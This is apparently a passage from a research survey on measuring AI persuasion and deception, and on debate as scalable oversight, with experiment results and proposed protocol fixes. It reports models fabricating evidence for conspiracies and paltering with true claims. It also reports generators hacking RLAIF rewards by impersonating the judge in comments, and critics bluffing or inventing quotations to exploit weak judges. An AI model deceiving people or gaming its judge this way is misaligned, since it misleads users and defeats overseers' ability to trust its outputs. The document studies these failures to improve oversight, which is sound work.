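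But the score doesn't measure honesty. Gemini has the highest difference in the table even though 89% of its claims for the conspiracies were false. Its falsehoods were less effective than its arguments for the truth, which raised its score. A model could also raise its score by using false evidence for a true conclusion. Researchers should therefore report both shifts as well as the difference, and check separately whether the claims are true.

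The method also needs ground truth, which most of the political positions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study don't have. Nobody can say whether a ten-point move toward supporting higher taxes is a move toward the truth. A researcher can still check the model's factual claims.

### Fact-checking every claim

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. As the table shows, this removed most of its false claims and reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two thirds, while it remained about as good at arguing against them. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't promote the conspiracy at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did promote the conspiracy, it had only 64% of the effect that GPT-4o had without the accuracy instruction.

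A model can mislead people with true statements, a practice called paltering, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, models promoting a conspiracy still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Checking each claim separately will not catch this, because the model conceals context without fabricating anything.

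Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose checking the listener's beliefs as well as the speaker's claims. Their measure, belief misalignment, is how far the listener's beliefs end up from the facts. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer who thought there was a 50% chance of one is 90% sure after talking to the seller. The buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the seller only mentioned "plentiful parking". A measure of belief change alone would give 0.4, the same as if the buyer had correctly moved from 50% to 10%.

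Abdulhai and colleagues found that this measure matched human judgments of deception better than four alternatives, and that training against it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The measure can catch paltering, but only about facts the experimenter thought to list. The listener in the study was a language model. With human listeners, the researcher would have to ask about each fact before and after the conversation, and the questions might reveal what the seller was hiding.

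A scoring rule that uses fact-checks should count false claims rather than calculate the percentage of claims that are false. Otherwise, a speaker can lower the penalty for one damaging false claim by adding twenty harmless true ones. This would be easy for speakers who already try to persuade by making many claims.

### Restricting speakers to fixed evidence

The Old Bailey task limits the prosecutor to a list of evidence. This makes fabrication much easier to detect, because an auditor can check each factual claim against the list instead of searching the web. The models still fabricated despite this limit.

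Software could enforce the rule. The speaker would choose items by number, and the judge would see the original text of each item beside the speaker's argument. A prosecutor could no longer pass off an invented note as part of the record, and misquoting a witness would be riskier. The judge should also be told that only the numbered items are evidence, because the speaker could still include a made-up fact in the argument.

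A speaker could still mislead the judge by choosing which items to show. It would help to give the judge the whole list, if the judge has time to read it, or to add an opponent who can point out what the speaker left out. Either change makes the test less like ordinary persuasion, in which people usually hear one side and can't see what the speaker knows. A fixed list is therefore better for testing whether a model argues honestly than for estimating how far it could sway voters.

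### Measuring belief again after a correction

After a model had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, Costello and colleagues had to undo any harm this might have caused. Participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction.

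A researcher could score a speaker by what people believe after a correction. In the fourth experiment, corrections reversed the effect of promoting conspiracies but preserved the effect of arguing against them, so a speaker scored this way would get credit for persuading people with sound arguments but not with falsehoods.

The result is hard to interpret because the correction was also a persuasive conversation. Models that simply argued against a conspiracy lowered belief by about 12 points, so some of the 19-point drop may have come from new arguments rather than from withdrawing the false ones. A correcting model that makes mistakes could also talk people out of true beliefs. And because speakers can mislead people with true claims, a correction should supply missing context as well as rebut false claims.

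Timing is another weakness, because participants heard the correction immediately, whereas someone misled outside an experiment might hear it weeks later or never. People may also become more skeptical without a correction if they deal with the same speaker repeatedly. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success with wrong answers declined by about 1.6 points with each question, but its success with right answers didn't decline significantly. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A study with a single conversation misses this loss of trust and may overstate how much a speaker gains by deceiving people.

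Researchers who assign false targets owe participants a correction anyway, so they need to add only one question to measure belief again afterward. A follow-up a month later would take more work, but it would show whether the correction lasted.

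## Debates judged by non-experts: does the correct side win?

Debate gives a persuasive speaker an opponent who has the same information and can win by pointing out invented evidence or missing context. Since 2022, several groups have tested whether debate helps non-experts pick the right answer.

### The bet behind debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The game has four steps:

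1. Two AI debaters see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. That debater wins, and training makes both debaters better at winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than compare everything about the two places.

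The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. Otherwise, training will favor lies that the opponent can't refute to the judge's satisfaction.

The correct side does win on some mathematical questions. Suppose Alice says that there are 180 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can't count them all but can ask her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 180, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. The judge then asks her to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

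Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory. A judge limited to quick computations can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single unopposed answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. The researchers offer this only as an analogy, because human judges make mistakes and real arguments rarely divide so neatly into parts.

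"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, named the digit they would argue for, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen by an honest debater and a liar. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, so debaters should commit to an answer before they argue. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, which gave the classifier a protection that judges of ordinary arguments don't have.

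### Why win rate and accuracy can move apart

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Most later experiments assign the answers instead, so one debater has to defend a wrong one.

Suppose a debater gets the right answer in half of its debates. It wins a share $c$ of those debates, and a share $w$ of the debates in which it defends the wrong answer. Then

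$$\text{win rate} = \frac{c + w}{2}, \qquad \text{judge's accuracy} = \frac{c + (1 - w)}{2}.$$

Winning more often with the wrong answer raises the win rate and lowers the judge's accuracy. In this invented example, a developer trains a debater in two different ways against the same opponent:

| Debater | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Win rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
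| After training A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| After training B | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Judged by win rate alone, the two kinds of training look equally good. The win rate is even less informative when a model debates a copy of itself, because it is always 50%, no matter how often the judge is right.

By the same arithmetic, an honest debater that concedes whenever it has the wrong answer can win at most half of its debates. Against a copy that always argues, it wins $c/2$ of them, where $c$ is the judge's accuracy, compared with 50% if it also argues every time. The difference is 6 points if the judge is right 88% of the time and 20 points if the judge is right 60% of the time, so a debater gains less from defending wrong answers when the judge is more accurate.

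Defending a wrong answer isn't always deception, because the debater may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models won more debates when they defended their own view. This is weak support for the idea that lying is harder, because the questions had no correct answers and the judge was a language model. But when another model compared individual arguments, it preferred the ones that went against the debater's own view.

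### Consultancy, a debate with one side missing

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound right to someone who can't tell whether it is right.

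Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. But a chatbot usually tries to give the right answer, while a consultant has to defend a wrong one half the time.

### From no gain to 88%

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long story, and the judges did no better than without the arguments. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counterarguments. Judges who saw only the story and selected excerpts were right 74.8% of the time,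 while those who also read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The writers earned a bonus when judges chose their side, and a larger one if that side was wrong. In one debate about an alien spaceship, the wrong answer mentioned bounty hunters, although the story has none. The writer defending it called the argument for the correct answer "deceptive". A judge with little time can't easily tell whether such an accusation is honest.

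These judges could spend up to five minutes looking for the answer in the story themselves. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read it and could show the judge short quotations, which the software highlighted as genuine. Each side wrote its opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then asked questions and decided when to end the debate.

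Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups of sessions weren't perfectly comparable.

The mistakes help explain the difference. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skillful speakers to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, though they acknowledge that the wrong side would improve too.

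With GPT-4 as the speaker, judges chose the correct answer about as often in debate (78%) as in consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges caught it 87% of the time, and an opponent adds little when lies are already easy to spot.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one that a model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Hearing an expert at all therefore accounted for about 18 of the 28 percentage points gained over no help, and the debate format added about 10.

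Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were, using language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, much like training A in the table. This is encouraging for the original bet, but the study varied persuasiveness by choosing among a model's existing arguments, and its judges were not human.

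Hiding the story from judges may explain much of the improvement since Parrish's experiments, though the later debates were also longer and more interactive. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak model judge directly when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. This suggests that debate helps mostly by giving the judge evidence.

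### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which more people have strong views than on an obscure science fiction story. Thirty-four people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 skeptics judged whether each claim was true before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

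| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For skeptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.2). Both groups improved by about 7 points during debates, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics somewhat more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 60% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39% of skeptics. The difference between the groups in debate's advantage over consultancy is uncertain, since a test of whether belief changed the effect of debate gave p = 0.13.

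*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments and the largest, with 507 participants. They judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

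| What judges did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

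The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Some of the 16-point gain from debate may still be due to chance, because the debate judges started 10 points below the consultancy group, and a group that starts unusually low tends to improve somewhat anyway. The percentages imply about 92 debate judges, so a 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but that difference isn't significant by itself with groups this small.

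The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes non-experts reliable judges, since more than four in ten still chose the wrong claim.

### Juries and weighted votes

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges, or giving more weight to better ones. The usual argument for a jury is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three judges each have a probability $p$ of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

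$$p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p).$$

When each judge is right 61% of the time, the majority is right 66% of the time. When each judge is right 41% of the time, the majority is right only 37% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. A jury helps only if the debate gets individual judges above 50%.

The 2026 results fit this fairly well. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate, and the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised this to 65.3%. More confident judges were more accurate, with those at least 75% confident being right 74% of the time. But the percentages imply about 72 groups, so weighting added only about two correct verdicts. Carro and colleagues also calculated both votes from judgments already collected for other conditions, so weighted voting still needs its own experiment.

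Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they had talked it over. Voting also takes less effort, since the judges don't have to meet.

### Language models as judges

Replacing the human judges with models would save far more money, but the results are mixed. In the 2026 experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which wasn't quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could still lead them to abandon correct answers.

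Juries of models didn't reliably help either. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three identical models that didn't have to reach a consensus, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges were more likely to switch when they were wrong. Copies of one model probably share many of the same mistakes, which violates the theorem's assumption that judges err independently.

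Rahman and colleagues got better results with model judges. GPT-4o judges given the human participants' demographic details and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. A model judge therefore has to be tested on the kind of question it will decide.

### A few fact-checks can be worse than none

Letting the judge check a small number of claims can help the wrong side win. In an experiment with Llama models, two debaters argued about invented countries that they had read about and the judge had not. The judge could put a limited number of questions to another model that had the text and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

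| Questions allowed | Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | Smaller judge (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except those in the last row, which come from only 39. The larger judge made almost five times as many mistakes with two checks as with none.

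In the transcripts, the new mistakes had two main causes. Sometimes the judge checked a basically true statement by the honest debater, and the checker rejected it over a detail. For example, the honest debater said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the checker answered "no". This caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded that the whole argument was sound. This caused about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

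When the judge checks only one or two claims, it gives a lot of weight to whichever ones it happened to pick. A dishonest debater could exploit this by filling its argument with true but irrelevant statements. Nobody has repeated the experiment with human judges, but people can easily make the same mistake. Requiring the judge to say, before each check, how a "yes" or a "no" should change the verdict would help. The debaters could also choose the claim to check, since they know which one the case depends on.

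### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments trained a debater against human judges. Rahman and colleagues used existing models without further training, as did Carro and colleagues. Khan and colleagues used a model's predictions to select arguments. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment probably came closest to such training, since they competed on a leaderboard for several months and learned the result of every debate.

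The earlier work on approval ratings found that training can greatly increase how often people accept wrong answers. In a debate, each side might learn to expose the other's tricks as quickly as the other learns them. Or both sides might learn to sound confident, quote selectively and accuse each other of lying, until the judge can't tell which side is right. Researchers have trained debaters with model judges, but those results may not hold for human judges.

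The experiments also test an easier kind of oversight than the proposal is meant for. The debaters usually knew more than the judge because they had read a text, and a short quotation could often settle the question. A system that reasons much better than its judge might make an argument that no quotation can settle, or one so long that an honest opponent can't find the error. The experimenters also chose the wrong answers in advance. A trained debater that could choose its own wrong answers would look for the falsehood people are most likely to believe, so an average over fixed questions may understate the risk.

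### Improving the protocol

An easy way to improve debates is to have both debaters write each turn before seeing the other's. When they take turns one after the other, the second speaker can answer the first and also gets the last word. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues found a strong advantage for the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. Randomizing the order keeps this advantage from favoring the correct side on average, but speaking order still decides some debates. Simultaneous turns remove the advantage. The judge should also receive both statements at once, because Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often take longer to write, and the delay could give them away.

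Verified quotations are probably more important. Khan and colleagues used software to mark whether each quotation matched the story, and told the judges to trust only those that did. They warn that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Verification works best when one agreed text contains the answer, and would be much harder for a question about the whole scientific literature.

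If organizers record each judge's answer and confidence before the debate, they can count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Organizers can also use the first answers to assign judges so that the debate and consultancy groups start with equal accuracy. That would have avoided the 10-point difference in the 2026 experiment.

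Hiring several judges is worth the money if a pilot shows that individual judges do better than chance and don't all make the same mistakes. The judges should vote separately, and the organizers should choose how to weight their votes before seeing the results.

Finally, organizers should report how much more accurate judges are with debate than with consultancy, instead of the debaters' win rates. For human judges, the figures are surprisingly similar across experiments:

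| Experiment | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers | 74% | 84% | 10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% | 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 49% | 58% | 9 |

Measuring how much debate improves judge accuracy over consultancy rewards a debater for helping the judge, but the result depends heavily on the kind of consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared several kinds, using a language model as the judge. On hard questions, accuracy was 65.7% with debate and 56.7% with a single consultant, a gain of 9 points. When the judge instead read a consultant for each answer, with neither replying to the other, accuracy was 62.0% and the gain fell to 3.7 points. On easy questions,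 the gain fell from 9 points to 0.3. Most of the benefit in that experiment therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

A consultant who is wrong half the time is an unusually bad adviser. Michael and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when a human consultant had the right answer and 60% when it had the wrong one. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges reacted in the same way, the judges' accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%, slightly higher than with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it doesn't force the consultant to defend false answers. Using the same design would test whether debate improves on an ordinary chatbot, and including a consultant for each side would test whether the debaters need to answer each other at all.

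## Training debaters to win over a weaker judge

Debaters rewarded for winning during training learn whatever wins, while the judge usually stays the same. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to find that such training made a judge more accurate, after an earlier attempt had found no clear gain. That paper assigned each debater an answer to defend. Newer experiments let the first debater choose its own answer, so it never has to argue for one it thinks is wrong. All of these training runs used a language model as the judge, so none measured how well the trained debaters can fool people.

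### Adding a critic to the reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model takes the place of the human rater. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent makes such a judge harder to exploit. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics:

1. The model, acting as the generator, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
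2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic and writes a critique of the solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. Its weights never change.
4. The judge does this eight times. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic gets the rest.

If six of the eight votes favor the generator, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so every vote against the generator raises the critic's reward, even when the solution is right.

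The researchers had an answer key but kept it out of the training. They used it to calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_+ W_- - R_- W_+}{\sqrt{(R_+ + R_-)(W_+ + W_-)(R_+ + W_+)(R_- + W_-)}}.$$

Here $R_+$ and $R_-$ are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the same for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one who accepts solutions at random scores about 0. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 90 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. If the generator then learns to persuade the judge to accept 680 of the right solutions and 240 of the wrong ones, its average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

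Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge exploitation. The MCC can also fall if the generator stops making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remain. But in the runs without a critic, the generator's accuracy eventually fell too, which improvement at mathematics can't explain.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
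| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67, or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the answer key. This figure is quite uncertain, because the reported intervals imply a gain from debate of between 0.7 and 3.5 points, or 16% to 75% of the gap if the other figures were exact. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent and the answer-key figure comes from a single training run.

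The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy and the MCC fell. The generator learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

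Slower training may explain some of this difference. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Running the baseline at the same lower rate would help test this. But neither player was clearly improving after about 40% of the training steps, and accuracy still didn't collapse, so debate probably did more than delay a collapse. In early tests, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

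### The critic exploited the judge too

These results depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the judge favored the longer ones, and the critic won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. This makes sense because a generator gains nothing by being right if the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players.

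They tried limiting the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at greater length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the debate.

Word limits, like style control on Chatbot Arena, don't prevent other tricks. Even with the limits, the critic sometimes used capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The limits can also exclude good criticism. A subtle error in a long proof might take 300 words to explain, and a critic without that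 much space may do better with a short bluff.

Instructions didn't keep the critic honest either. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end. When the researchers instead instructed it to make the strongest case against the solution, training produced the same behavior. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

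We can't tell how much of the critic's behavior was deception. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore recognize many of the right solutions, but this doesn't show whether it recognized a solution as right while attacking it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Once training is over, they would keep only the generator's first answer. But one model plays both generator and critic, so the model that users get has also practiced bluffing. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors kept fabricating on tasks they hadn't trained on, so a developer should check whether the same happens here. Giving the critic its own weights would reduce this risk but would double the memory needed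 for weights.

### Why another team's judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The generator became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Accuracy rose even though the judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, accepts only 30% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. It now rejects most right solutions, but they are still rewarded more often than wrong ones, so training still favors them. Their advantage has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 20, which would tend to slow learning.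 If the critic removed that advantage, accuracy would stop improving.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Task difficulty is a plausible explanation because a critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and has to win some other way.

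But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. On harder problems, with a more capable model, Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until they limited the length of its critiques. Speaking last doesn't explain the difference, because the critic did so in both teams' main experiments. The judge's strength probably matters. Weakening Kenton and colleagues' judge brought back the bluffing, and letting the generator answer the critique then restored most of the lost accuracy. The simplest test would be to repeat Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques and no other change.

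### When a critique gives the judge a better label

A critic can help training only if it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this without training any models. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and wrong ones. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

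| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
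| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as successful in five of eight cases because they compare it with consultancy. For training, it is more useful to compare debate with a judge who reads only the solution, as in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, and by that measure debate helped in four cases. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate did better than consultancy only because the consultant's one-sided defense made the judge worse.

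In the three successful logic and code pairings, the judge's false positive rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while it rejected correct solutions about as often. Reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing false negatives, because accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. On code, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because the critic makes its mistakes on harder problems. But if the critic is rewarded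 for winning, a judge who mostly follows it gives it a strong incentive to bluff.

Rebuttals made no difference to these judges, though they helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. This may be because the critics here could agree with a solution and were not trained to win, so there was less bluffing to rebut.

### A flaw that neither side can find

A wrong argument can also win because nobody can find the error, even if the judge is careful and the critic has plenty of room to respond. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, and it arose in their debate experiments with human participants.

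Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these statements are true. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. So Alice and Bob both know that one statement is false, but not which one.

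If Bob has to choose a range to dispute, he has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and his chance of choosing correctly both times is one in a hundred, so she will almost always win. This is deception under the definition used here because she internally represents her conclusion as false, even though she couldn't point to the false step herself. Training on such wins would reward her for making long arguments that are hard to check.

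The original theory of debate avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could simply find the factor.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate that Bob can win without finding the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

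1. Alice, the prover, states whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is. The more probable he considers her answer, the larger her small initial reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
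4. Alice gains the difference between Bob's two probabilities if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces Bob's new probability.

With $k$ levels still to go, Alice's average reward for a round is

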